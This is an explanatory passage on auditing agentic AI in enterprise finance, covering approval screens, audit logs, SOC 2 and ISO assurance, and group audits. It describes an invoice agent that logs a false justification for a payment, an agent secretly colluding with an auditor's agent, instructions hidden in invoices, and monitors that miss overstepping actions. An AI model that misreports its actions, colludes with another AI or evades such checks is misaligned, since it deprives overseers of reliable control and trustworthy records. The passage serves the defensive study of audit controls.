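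Conflicts can also arise between systems that auditors review one at a time. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed technology company with agents in four business systems. Both writers work at PwC, which sells advice on enterprise controls. One of the company's agents handles sales, another records the revenue, a third buys the outside services needed to fulfil the contracts, and the fourth updates sales commissions. Every access review passes, and no single system contains a conflict of duties. Over nine months, the agents' combined actions produce 87 cases in which the commission exceeds the margin left after outside costs. A manual analysis of margins eventually reveals the pattern.

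Acciarri and Sullivan conclude that company controls assume people act, systems enforce the rules and auditors read the logs, and that agents undermine all three assumptions at once. Their story has no details a reader could check, and ordinary software that passed data between the four systems could have caused the same loss. Their advice is still sound. They want companies to track each transaction through every system with shared identifiers, and to look for conflicts along the whole chain. In the pump example, an auditor could ask which model, instructions and documents were behind each account that touched the invoice. If two accounts share all of these, the auditor should count them as one actor.

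### Approval

The company requires a manager to approve every payment above $10,000, including the $18,000 pump invoice. To test this control, an auditor samples these payments and checks that an authorised manager approved each one before the money left. A recorded click proves that the manager consented, but the manager may not have compared the invoice amount with what the warehouse received.

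Most of the data on how people handle agents' requests comes from software development, where an agent asks before it runs a command. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

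In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, and people at work may do better because the testers had no systems of their own to lose. These caveats explain the low overall rate more easily than the decline over a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than trust, and the decline fits that suggestion.

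*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports higher refusal rates, though they are still far from reassuring. Participants approved between 40% and 67% of the requests in which an agent went beyond its task. The highest approval rate came from people who had written rules for the agent beforehand, but they saw only the requests that their rules sent to them for approval, so the rules may not have caused the higher rate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

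How often reviewers approve unsafe requests depends heavily on what they are shown. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Volunteers approved 55.0% of these unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, 43.3% when they also saw the exact details, and 32.5% when they had the original instructions and a full history as well. Organising the same facts around the outcome lowered the share to 24.2%, though this last improvement could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the outcome-based screen. Since half the requests were bad, the volunteers had more reason to be alert than a manager who sees a bad invoice a few times a year.

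Showing managers the full history takes little extra time. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 38.6 seconds with the full history. If 2,000 of the company's invoices exceed $10,000 each year, the full history adds about 12 hours of review a year. A manager who sees only "Pay $18,000, order matched" will probably approve the payment, while one who sees that the agent raised the order from 100 units to 120 this morning, and that the warehouse received 100, has a reason to call the buyer. An auditor should therefore check what the approval screen shows as well as whether the manager approved. With management's agreement, the auditor can also place invoices with known errors among the real ones, block them from payment, and count how many the manager rejects.

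The company might instead have another model give the approval. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But the experimenters had inserted those commands, so the result doesn't show whether the check tends to miss the same problems as the agent. A version from March 2026, which used a Claude model to review agents built on Claude, let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The line about the phone call on the pump invoice could lead to the same mistake.

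### Logs

A log is a system's record of its actions. Auditors use it to test other controls, for example to see when a manager approved a payment, so a faulty log weakens several tests. They check that logging was on all year, that few people can edit the entries, and that a sample of entries agrees with the transactions. If the program is fixed, they can also read its code to learn when it writes an entry. If it writes one for every payment, a missing entry means no payment took place. Auditors need to know this because a sample drawn from the log includes only recorded actions, so it can't reveal omissions.

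According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's audit records include references to the files it accessed to answer a user. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Zack Korman, who works at the security company, discovered by chance in July 2025 that some records left them out, while he was testing a product. Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August, and later tests reported in Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found the files listed. But according to heise online's *AI assistant*, another researcher, Michael Bargury, had raised the problem at a conference in August 2024, so some customers' logs may have been incomplete for a year. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical" and told Pistachio on 14 August that it did not plan to notify customers.

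An auditor who used those logs in 2024 would have seen entries with a user and a time, and no sign that anything was missing. The fix applied only to later entries, and heise online points out that customers may never be able to trace the earlier accesses.

Some omissions from audit logs are by design. According to a Microsoft training page, Copilot's audit records don't identify the user's device or cover its use in Teams meetings without a transcript. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) explains why administrators may see the user, the time and the files, but not the prompt. A missing prompt matters more for an agent than for a fixed program because the prompt helps determine what the agent does.

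The log entries for the pump invoice look complete. They show the changed order, the cleared mismatch, the second agent's release and the manager's approval in the right sequence. The agent gave "Quantity confirmed with buyer" as the reason for the change, but its only source was the supplier's invoice. An auditor who accepts that reason as support for the payment is taking the supplier's word for what the company owes. Asking the buyer or checking the warehouse's count would expose the error. To test whether the log is complete, the auditor can check that each payment in a source outside the system, such as the bank statement, also appears in the log.

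### Who controls the evidence

Auditors usually take independence to mean that they should not review their own work or have a stake in the result. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an audit of an agent also needs independent tools and evidence. They grade each audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor's AI shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence unnoticed. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even a regulator's own auditor would get a 0 if it used the company's model to review the agent's own account of its actions.

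Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to an agent that matches invoices, with four possible faults: a supplier's note suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice carries changed payee details, an operator alters the log afterwards, or the agent secretly coordinates with the auditor's own agent. In one arrangement, an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on logs that the operator can change. They calculate that this would find and report 5.9% of the faults involving notes and duplicates, and none of the others. A stronger arrangement, in which an outside firm uses a different vendor's model, a fixed program to match invoices, and protected records, would find and report between 77.3% and 90% of the faults, depending on the type.

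These percentages are calculated from assumptions, not measured. The 5.9%, for instance, is a 9.9% chance that the second agent catches a fault times a 60% chance that the team reports it, and other plausible assumptions give anything from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out what the human auditors find by themselves, which could be most of what a good team finds. The zero for altered logs is more reliable, because if an operator can rewrite a log without leaving a trace, no auditor can discover the change from that log, regardless of who appointed the auditor or which model the auditor uses.

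A company can expose such changes by regularly depositing a digital fingerprint of the log with an outside party. This protects existing entries but can't supply missing ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a service that fingerprinted web pages but read only the first 8,388,608 bytes. The fingerprint of a longer page was correct but covered only that first part. They therefore want each important record to show whether the observation was complete, what it was drawn from and what it left out. Fingerprints would not have supplied the file names missing from Copilot's audit records in 2025.

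### Controls that work whoever the actor is

Other controls do not depend on the actor's judgement or honesty. Neither a person nor a program can read an encrypted disk without the key. A locked server room keeps intruders out regardless of which software inside pays the invoices, so an auditor can treat last year's test of the lock much as before.

Hard spending limits are the most useful example for payments. The company pays about $400,000 per working day. If its bank refuses to pay out more than $600,000 a day, the company can lose no more than that in a day, even if the agent acts on every hostile invoice it receives. The bank can also restrict payments to a list of approved accounts. Either control works only if the agent cannot change it. A limit in the agent's prompt is only an instruction, which the agent may misread or other text may override.

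Encryption likewise protects data from an agent only if the agent doesn't hold the key. It is safer to keep data away from an agent that doesn't need them. Microsoft has a setting that hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot, and VentureBeat notes that it works whether the threat is a coding error or a malicious email. Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Anthropic calls this safe but laborious, because every new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

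None of these limits stops the pump payment. The amount is small, the supplier's account is on the approved list, and the agent needs to read the invoice to do its job. The company's old matching program would stop the payment, provided that it runs after the agent and uses a delivery record the agent can't change. It would find 120 pumps on the invoice and 100 in the warehouse, and refuse to release the $18,000. Because the program contains no AI model, it can't share the agent's blind spots, although both will be wrong if the warehouse clerk entered 120 in the delivery record.

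## What service reports and certificates cover

The company runs its old matching program on its own computers, where its auditor can test it. The model the agent uses usually runs on a supplier's computers. A supplier with thousands of customers can't let each customer's auditor test its controls, so it pays one auditor to examine them and write a report that all the customers' auditors can use.

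Many customers can rely on one supplier's report because they share a system. If a payroll bureau calculates tax for 2,000 employers with one program, a test of that program is evidence for all of them. Customers of an AI model share its servers and weights, but each customer adds its own prompt, tools and documents, which help determine what the agent does. A supplier's report can be good evidence about the shared parts without covering what each customer adds.

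### SOC 1 and SOC 2

The best-known reports are System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the framework for them. The auditor who writes a SOC report is called the service auditor.

A SOC 1 report covers controls at the supplier that affect its customers' financial reporting. The supplier states its control objectives, such as paying each approved invoice once and for the approved amount, and the service auditor examines whether the controls achieve them. For a SOC 2 report, the service auditor compares the controls with criteria that the AICPA publishes in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

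Security is the only compulsory category in a SOC 2 report, according to *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a guide from Secureframe, which sells SOC 2 compliance software. Suppliers add the other categories depending on what they have promised their customers. A supplier can therefore hold a SOC 2 report even if nobody has examined whether its system processes data accurately.

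Both reports come in two types. A type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on one date. A type 2 report adds tests of how the controls operated over a period, often six to twelve months, and the results of those tests. The PCAOB tells auditors that a report without such tests is not evidence that the controls operated effectively. Suppliers of new products often start with type 1, so an auditor may well receive one for a new agent.

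Each report also contains a system description, where the supplier's management describes the services, software, people and procedures that the report covers. The service auditor's opinion covers only what is in that description.

### When the auditor needs a supplier's report

Under AS 2201, a supplier's services count as part of a company's internal control if they are part of its information system. An agent that approves invoices and releases payments clearly qualifies. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) summarises the AICPA's new practice aid on AI, which advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI, including indirectly through functions outside accounting.

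The PCAOB lets the auditor get evidence about a supplier by obtaining a service auditor's report, testing controls at the supplier, or testing the company's own controls over what the supplier delivers. The company might, for example, reprocess a selection of items and compare the results. If the company runs the old matching program on every invoice after the agent has finished, the auditor can test that program and may not need a report to show that the agent matches invoices accurately.

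But suppose the company has no such check. It rents its agent from a software vendor. The vendor keeps the agent's tools and records on a cloud host's servers and sends each invoice to a model that an AI laboratory runs. The company's financial year ends on 31 December 2026. The vendor supplies a SOC 1 type 2 report with a clean opinion for the 12 months to 30 September 2026. The PCAOB lists what the company's auditor has to assess before relying on the report.

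### The period of the tests

The auditor compares the period the service auditor tested with the date of management's assessment of controls, here 31 December. The report covers nine months of the company's year. In the other three months, the company pays about 50,000 invoices worth $25 million, which is more than its annual profit. The opinion on internal control also applies to the year-end, and nobody tested the vendor's controls at that date.

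When the gap is significant, the PCAOB requires the auditor to ask the company's management whether it has noticed changes in the supplier's controls. Possible signs include a notice from the supplier, new contact people, different reports, an amended contract or errors in processing. The need for further evidence grows with the length of the gap, the importance of the service, any known errors and the significance of any changes. To get that evidence, the auditor can evaluate the company's own checks, contact the supplier through the company, ask for a service auditor to do more work, or visit the supplier.

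Suppliers often try to cover the gap with a bridge letter, in which management declares that it knows of no material change in controls since the period ended. Nobody has audited that declaration, and it may be true yet leave out the change that matters. If the laboratory releases a new model in November after its usual tests and approvals, its release controls have not changed, but the invoice company's control has. OpenAI had tested the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, and a service auditor who sampled release approvals might have found no deviation. The company's auditor should therefore ask about new models as well as changes in controls.

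Readers can also overlook when the vendor introduced the agent. If the report covers the 12 months to 30 September and the agent replaced the vendor's matching program on 1 October, the service auditor tested only the old program, even though the cover shows the right product name and a 2026 date. If the agent replaced it on 1 September, the report covers one month of the agent's work. A random sample of 25 invoices from the whole period would include about two that the agent handled, and two clean results would rule out only failure rates above 78%, at 95% confidence.

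### Hosting and behaviour

The auditor must also check which applications the report covers, which controls the service auditor tested, and how those controls relate to the ones the company needs. A vendor may sell the agent as an add-on to a payments platform and describe only the platform in its report. The auditor can easily find that omission by comparing the product names.

It is harder to notice that the tests concern the wrong property. A service auditor can thoroughly examine the servers that run an agent without examining any of the agent's decisions. The table compares questions the company's auditor might have with controls that often appear in suppliers' reports.

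| The auditor's question | A related control at the supplier | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent pay only for goods the company received? | Staff monitor the service and restore it after an interruption | Whether the agent's decisions were right |
| Does the agent handle invoices as it did in March? | Staff test and approve each new model before release | How the new model handles this company's invoices |
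| Can a vendor's email or invoice steer the agent? | The system blocks logins without a valid account | Instructions in a document that the agent is supposed to read |
| Can outsiders read the company's stored invoices? | The supplier encrypts stored data and limits who holds the keys | Little, if the tests cover this product and period |

The assurance in the last row transfers well because encryption works the same way for every customer, and the company's auditor could hardly test it better alone.

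A SOC 2 report comes closer to addressing the first question if it includes processing integrity, which concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. But the service auditor judges this against the supplier's own objectives, and a laboratory offering a general-purpose model is unlikely to promise that the model will recognise a part delivery. Accurate processing may then mean only that each customer gets a complete answer to its own request.

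Differences in how customers set up their agents create another gap. Suppose the vendor has 2,000 customers, each with its own prompt and permissions, and the service auditor examines 25 of these set-ups at random. The invoice company's set-up has a 1.25% chance of being included. This would not matter for shared code, because any customer's copy shows how all the others work. If the auditor finds no problems in the sampled prompts, that shows the vendor usually keeps prompts in order, but the invoice company's prompt may still tell the agent to accept any explanation for a missing delivery.

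Even if the service auditor tested the right control, the risk it addresses may have grown. EY's *How AI vulnerability discovery is rapidly reshaping SOC reporting* describes AI systems that combine several minor software flaws into a break-in within minutes or hours. Suppliers that take weeks or months to fix critical flaws may need to do it in days. A service auditor could correctly confirm that a supplier always met its 30-day limit, but that result would no longer be very reassuring. EY advises suppliers on these reports and gains if they order more testing, but its advice to check whether the deadline is short enough, as well as whether the supplier met it, is sensible.

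### Suppliers behind the supplier

The invoice company has a contract with the vendor, but most of the agent's judgement comes from the laboratory's model. In SOC reports, a subservice organisation is a supplier's supplier whose controls are needed, together with the supplier's own, to meet the supplier's objectives or promises. The vendor can deal with such an organisation in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the description covers the laboratory's relevant controls and the service auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, the description names the laboratory's service and the controls the vendor expects it to have, but the examination excludes those controls.

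Carving out the laboratory is often the only practical choice, because a large laboratory has little reason to open its systems to the auditor of every software vendor that uses its model. The practice is proper and the report discloses it, but readers are mistaken if they assume the clean opinion also covers the laboratory. In this case, the service auditor may have tested how the vendor sends invoices to the model and records the answers, but not the system that produced them.

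The company's auditor can also ask for the laboratory's and the cloud host's reports, but the periods they cover may not match. Suppose that within 2026 the vendor's report covers January to September, the laboratory's January to June and the host's January to March. Service auditors' tests would then cover all three suppliers only from January to March. The host will probably issue another report before the audit ends, which would extend the overlap to June, but from July onward at least one supplier would still be untested. The laboratory's report may also be a SOC 2 on security, which would leave the accuracy of the agent's decisions untested all year.

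The problem is worse when the laboratory doesn't appear in the vendor's report at all. Vendors have to decide whether each supplier is a subservice organisation or an ordinary vendor, and the report need not treat the two in the same way. EY notes that this decision became a focus of the AICPA's guide to SOC 1 reports, and that online software and cloud systems often warrant consideration as subservice organisations. The case for considering a model that reads invoices and decides what to pay is at least as strong. But a developer can connect to a model with a few lines of code, and Fitzgerald points out that such a connection may never go through the purchasing department. The people who write the system description may not know about it. An auditor can check for omissions by asking the vendor which models process the company's invoices and who runs them, then looking for those names in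 the report.

### Controls the customer has to run

Suppliers design their systems assuming that customers will do certain things themselves. SOC reports list these as complementary user entity controls. For example, a payroll bureau may expect employers to check the staff list before each pay run, since the bureau can't know who has resigned. The cloud provider AWS publishes guidance to help its customers set up such controls, as part of what it calls a shared responsibility model.

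If the supplier's objectives can be met only with the customer's controls, the PCAOB requires the company's auditor to evaluate whether the company is applying them. For the invoice agent, the vendor might list the following:

- A named manager approves every change to the prompt.
- The company closes the accounts of employees who leave.
- An employee reviews each invoice that the agent paid despite a mismatch.
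- The company tests the agent on its own invoices after each new model.

The company's purchasing department may have confirmed that the opinion was clean and filed the report without assigning these tasks to anyone. The opinion openly depends on customers doing their part, so neither the service auditor nor the vendor has made a mistake. But nobody reviews the mismatches, so the control objective is not met for this company.

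This can happen even to a company that once did everything on the list. An employee used to resolve the old program's mismatches. The company introduced the agent partly to save that work, and moved the employee elsewhere. If the vendor's design still relies on a customer review, the company has removed a control that the vendor's report assumes, and the next report won't show the change.

The company's auditor can test these controls directly, without access to the vendor or the laboratory. If an employee compares every payment above $10,000 with the warehouse's count, the auditor can repeat some of the comparisons. The employee's check would catch the invoice for 120 pumps whatever the laboratory had done to its model. The vendor's list is therefore useful as a guide to what the vendor's controls do not cover.

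### The results and the service auditor

Service auditors can report deviations and still give a clean opinion, for example because another control caught the errors. The PCAOB has the company's auditor assess the test results as well as the opinion.

Suppose the service auditor sampled 25 changes to the agent and found that two went live without the required test. At that rate, a vendor that changes its agent every month makes about one untested change a year. The service auditor might accept that rate because the vendor can quickly restore an earlier version. The invoice company can't recover a mistaken payment as easily, so its auditor should find out what the two changes were and whether they affected payments.

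The PCAOB also requires the company's auditor to ask about the service auditor's reputation, competence and independence, for instance by contacting a professional organisation. Competence is a particular concern with AI, because a firm with long experience of testing passwords and backups may have nobody who can tell whether a supplier has tested a model properly. KPMG lists the examination team's skills among the issues that AI raises for SOC reports, along with data quality and model reliability.

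Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* suggests concern about the quality of SOC 2 work in general. It describes guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. Firms are carrying out more SOC 2 examinations, and the AICPA wants reviewers to identify the risks that come with the volume. This gives company auditors a reason to take the PCAOB's questions seriously, though it doesn't show how many reports are poor. Reading the test results carefully also doesn't help if the service auditor never did the tests.

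The company's auditor cannot shift any of its responsibility to the service auditor. The PCAOB tells auditors not to refer to a service auditor's report in their opinion on internal control. An investor who reads the opinion therefore sees only one firm's conclusion and can't tell that part of the evidence came from an examination of a vendor, or that the examination excluded a laboratory the vendor relies on.

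### AI in the SOC 2 criteria

As of early December 2026, SOC 2 has no criterion specific to AI. Service auditors use criteria from 2017. In 2022, the AICPA revised the accompanying "points of focus", which are characteristics a service auditor may consider when judging whether a supplier's controls meet a criterion. The criteria can still apply to an AI system, since they cover access and changes to any software within the system description, but none specifically addresses the ways a model can fail.

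The AICPA has proposed new criteria that would change this. A news release of 28 October 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, announced the draft, with comments due by 15 January 2027. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, poisoned data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management and automated decisions.

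The draft would cut the number of criteria from 61 to 50. Fitzgerald cites an analysis that found AI language in 17 of the 50, including 12 of the 20 that apply to every SOC 2 report. Several changes bear directly on the invoice agent. One point of focus covers prompt injection. Another covers evaluating third-party components, including AI models and the interfaces software uses to reach them, which would give service auditors a clearer reason to ask about the laboratory. The number of criteria for managing changes would rise from one to three. The new points of focus in the processing integrity category address AI in a system's inputs, processing and outputs.

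Even so, AI would enter the criteria only through points of focus, and suppliers don't have to satisfy each of these. Guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still in preparation. Suppliers would continue to choose their own controls and optional categories, so a report under the new criteria could omit processing integrity. Readers would still have to check what the service auditor had tested.

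The new criteria would apply to examinations that begin on or after 31 December 2027, although suppliers could adopt them early once they are final. Most reports covering 2027 will therefore probably use the old criteria. The AICPA is also consulting on the criteria for system descriptions (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). That revision may matter as much to customers, who rely on the description to learn whether a report covers an agent. Separately, the AICPA has joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

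### What an ISO certificate certifies

Many suppliers also hold certificates under standards written by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Independent certification bodies audit companies against these standards. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits during that time.

ISO 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, and ISO 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company identifies risks, decides what to do about them, checks the outcome and corrects its mistakes. ISO 42001 also requires the company to assess how its AI systems may affect people and society.

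The certification body checks whether the company has an AI management system and follows it. It does not set a maximum error rate for the company's products. A company may know that its model mishandles 2% of invoices for part deliveries, record the risk, assign someone to work on it and warn its customers. It could then meet ISO 42001 while the model kept making the same mistakes.

A company that reads an ISO 42001 certificate as approval of a vendor's agent is mistaken, because the certificate covers the vendor's management system. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires them to stop their clients from using the certification mark on a product or in any way that suggests the product conforms. A vendor can still give that impression by placing an ISO 42001 badge beside a description of its agent on its website.

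Each certificate has a scope statement, which names the activities the management system covers and often the products and locations too. The company seeking the certificate proposes the scope. It also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the security or AI controls it has chosen and explains why it left others out. For example, the vendor's ISO 27001 certificate might cover the hosting of its payments platform from an office in Dublin. If a team in Toronto develops the agent, the certificate may not cover that team's work. If the scope does include the agent's development, the customer learns that the vendor manages the security of that work systematically. This is useful when choosing a vendor, but it does not show how the agent treats a false claim about a phone call.

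A certificate also can't replace a type 2 report in a financial audit. It is usually a page or two long and doesn't describe the certifying auditor's tests or their results, so the company's auditor can't use it to assess what the PCAOB requires.

### The certificates of AI laboratories

AI laboratories publish lists of the reports and certificates they hold, and the wording shows that some are narrow in scope. In January 2025, Anthropic announced accredited certification under ISO 42001 for its AI management system. The certificate covers how Anthropic governs its work on AI, not any version of Claude. Anthropic has also listed an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports.

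In 2025, OpenAI described its SOC 2 type 2 report as covering particular products: its API (which other companies' software uses to access its models) and the versions of ChatGPT that it sells to organisations. That description would include an agent calling a model through the API, but not an accounts clerk pasting a supplier's invoice into a personal ChatGPT account, even if the same model answered.

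These documents give a customer some reason to trust how the two companies protect data and organise their work. None certifies that a model gives correct answers or resists instructions hidden in an invoice. Both companies have changed their products since 2025, so a customer needs the current scope statement and the full SOC report, which suppliers generally release only under a confidentiality agreement.

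The reports a company needs also depend on how it accesses the model. Several laboratories offer their models through large cloud providers, which may run the models on their own servers. A company that uses a model this way needs the cloud provider's report for the servers and access controls, because the laboratory's report may cover only the service the laboratory runs itself.

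## Combining audits of separate parts

The invoice company may have a separate report on each supplier behind its agent, and its auditor must then decide how much assurance the reports give together. Auditors of large companies have a similar task. A parent company and its subsidiaries publish one set of group accounts, and one firm, called the lead auditor or group auditor, signs the opinion on them. Other firms, called component auditors, often examine the subsidiaries. The rules for group audits specify who is responsible for the whole and require someone to test how the parts fit together, but neither is usual for the parts of an AI agent.

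### Why a group needs a lead auditor

More than one firm worked on 68% of the audits of Fortune 500 companies in 2021, and on 26% of all US public company audits, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Lead auditors often have no choice, because only six foreign countries let US auditors do audit work there, as *The use and characteristics of component auditors* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) points out. When Deloitte's St. Louis office audited the seed company Monsanto, five component auditors abroad did 20% to 45% of the work.

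Suppose a group has one subsidiary that makes pumps and another that sells them. The first makes a batch for $700,000 and sells it to the second for $1 million. The first subsidiary's accounts correctly show a profit of $300,000, and the second's correctly show pumps that cost $1 million. Two component auditors can approve these accounts without missing anything. But the group makes no profit on the pumps until the second subsidiary starts selling them to outside customers. Whoever combines the accounts has to remove the $300,000, and neither component auditor would notice if they didn't.

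### Direction, supervision and review

In most US group audits, the lead auditor supervises the component auditors and takes responsibility for their work. The PCAOB's *AS 1201* requires the lead auditor to tell them in writing what to examine. The current rules apply to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, summarises the other duties in its *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Planning and Supervision of Audits* (2022). The lead auditor informs the component auditors of the risks it has identified, discusses with them which procedures to perform, and has them report significant problems. It then reviews their work to see whether the results support their conclusions. How closely it supervises them depends on the risk and on their skill. The component auditors confirm in writing that they followed the instructions.

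The lead auditor must also do enough of the audit itself to justify signing the opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2101*, its involvement must match the risk of material errors in the parts that others examine. The lead auditor must also find out how well the other firms know the US independence rules and how much experience they have applying them.

In about 40 audits a year, the lead auditor divides responsibility with another firm instead of supervising it. This can happen when a company buys a subsidiary late in the year and the subsidiary already has its own auditor. The lead auditor's report then names the other firm and states how much of the company it audited, for example as a percentage of assets or revenue. The PCAOB's *AS 1206* still requires the lead auditor to make sure someone tests the consolidation (the step that combines the accounts), including transactions between subsidiaries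 such as the pump sale. If a subsidiary follows different accounting rules, one of the two firms has to audit the conversion. A firm ordinarily can't serve as lead auditor if the firms it divides responsibility with audit more than half of the company's assets or revenue.

The international standard, ISA 600, normally doesn't allow such a division. Its revised version, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2023, makes the partner in charge of the group audit responsible for directing and supervising component auditors and reviewing their work, with more attention where the risks are higher. According to the SEC notice, the original standard followed several large frauds at multinational groups with more than one auditor, and persistent deficiencies in group audits informed the revision.

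PCAOB inspectors reviewed work that foreign members of the six largest audit networks had done for lead auditors. They found significant deficiencies in about 32% of it in 2011, 38% in 2012 and 42% in 2013. Inspectors choose audits partly by risk, so these rates don't describe all such work. The rate fell in later years. Some component auditors had ignored instructions or failed to report problems. In a 2018 case, component auditors misrepresented their work to the lead auditor, which a written confirmation would not have prevented. There were also failures among lead auditors, including engagement partners who could not read the language of the foreign staff they were supervising.

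### Foreign auditors and misstatements

Since 2017, US lead auditors have had to disclose which other firms took part in each audit and how much of the work they did. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash used these disclosures to study 7,582 issuer-years (one company in one year) from April 2017 to April 2019, according to The Trusted Professional's *Study*. Where foreign component auditors did a larger share of the work, companies were more likely to misstate their accounts and report late, and they paid higher audit fees, but merely using a foreign auditor was not linked to these outcomes.

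The 2019 draft estimates the sizes of these effects from 3,675 companies. Among companies that used component auditors, those auditors did 2.5% of the hours at the 25th percentile and 30% at the 75th. Burke and colleagues found that moving from the lower share to the higher one raised the likelihood of a restatement, meaning a correction of accounts already published, by 54%. It also lengthened the audit delay by 18% and raised fees by 9%. Only 5.6% of the companies in the full sample restated their accounts, so the absolute increase in restatements is small. If a company's chance of a restatement were 5%, a 54% increase would bring it to 7.7%. The added delay may be little more than a day, because the draft measures delay from the filing deadline and the average company reported seven days early.

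In *The use and characteristics of foreign component auditors in U.S. multinational audits* (2018, revised 2020), Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash found the association with bad outcomes only for less competent auditors and for those facing barriers such as distance, low English proficiency or weak rule of law. They found no association for more competent auditors or where the rule of law was strong. The 2019 draft judged competence by the firm's number of qualified accountants and its experience in the client's industry. According to The Trusted Professional, competent firms' work had no association with bad outcomes even in the difficult countries, so these firms seem to have overcome the barriers.

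These results don't prove that component auditors cause misstatements, because lead auditors hand over more work when a company does more business abroad, and such companies may make more mistakes whoever audits them. The draft adjusts for size, complexity and the number of foreign subsidiaries. It also compares 376 audits with a high share of component work to 376 similar audits with a low share. The link to restatements persists in that comparison, though with weaker statistical support. But the draft can adjust only for what is in its data, and companies don't have to report how much business they do in each country. Restatements also include only the errors that somebody found.

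*Does Information on Audit Participants Explain Audit Quality of U.S. Multinational Corporations?*, by Downey and Bedard, also links foreign auditors to lower audit quality, even though the audits took more hours. But *Do Foreign Component Auditors Harm Financial Reporting Quality?* (2021) compared equivalent foreign subsidiaries of US companies and found better reporting where the lead auditor had engaged a component auditor.

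Both results can be true. Suppose a subsidiary has a 3% chance of a misstatement without a local auditor and a 2% chance with one. A company with one foreign subsidiary and no local auditor then has a 3% chance of a misstatement abroad. A company with ten foreign subsidiaries, each with a local auditor, has a chance of

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. The company with more component auditing has far more misstatements, even though every component auditor reduced them.

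### Two inspectors, different problems

A lead auditor may want to know whether anyone has inspected the component auditor's work, and who inspected it may matter. In *The Role of Engagement Characteristics in Internal Quality Reviews and PCAOB Inspections*, Downey, Boland and Bedard used confidential PCAOB data on work that foreign network firms did for audits of US companies. They examined the firms' internal reviews and the PCAOB's inspections, and corrected for how each programme selected audits.

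Internal reviewers were more likely to find deficiencies in less profitable audits and at firms with fewer professional staff, which suggests that those auditors lacked time or people. PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find serious deficiencies in more profitable audits and where the auditor had served the client for longer. Downey and colleagues take this as a sign of commercial pressure. A clean internal review is therefore weaker evidence than it seems when the audit is profitable and the client is long-standing. The same caution applies to a clean report on one part of an agent, because the result depends on what the examiner was inclined to look for.

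### Four clean reports and a double payment

Suppose separate examiners have approved, on good evidence, four parts of the invoice company's agent: the model, its tools, the data store and the payment system. This time the agent handles the pump invoice correctly and instructs the payment system to pay $15,000 for the 100 pumps that arrived. The system makes the payment, but its confirmation is late, so the tool reports that it received no reply. The agent tries again, and the tool gives the second attempt a new reference number. The payment system rejects any reference number that has already been used, but this one is new, so it pays another $15,000.

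Every part worked as specified. The model retried after an apparent failure, the tool reported the missing reply, the data store recorded both instructions, and the payment system paid each reference once. An examiner who tests only one of these parts has nothing to report. The mistake resembles the pump sale between subsidiaries, except that the rules there require someone to test the consolidation, while none of the agent's four examiners has to test what happens after a late reply.

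### Ten parts at 99%

A chain of good parts can be unreliable even without such failures. Suppose ten parts all have to work for a payment to come out right, each works 99% of the time, and their failures are independent. The chance that all ten work is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. If the agent needs twenty steps with the same reliability, the chance is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818

or about 82%. Over 200,000 invoices, that means about 19,000 failures with ten parts and 36,000 with twenty. For ten parts to reach 99% together, each would have to work 99.9% of the time.

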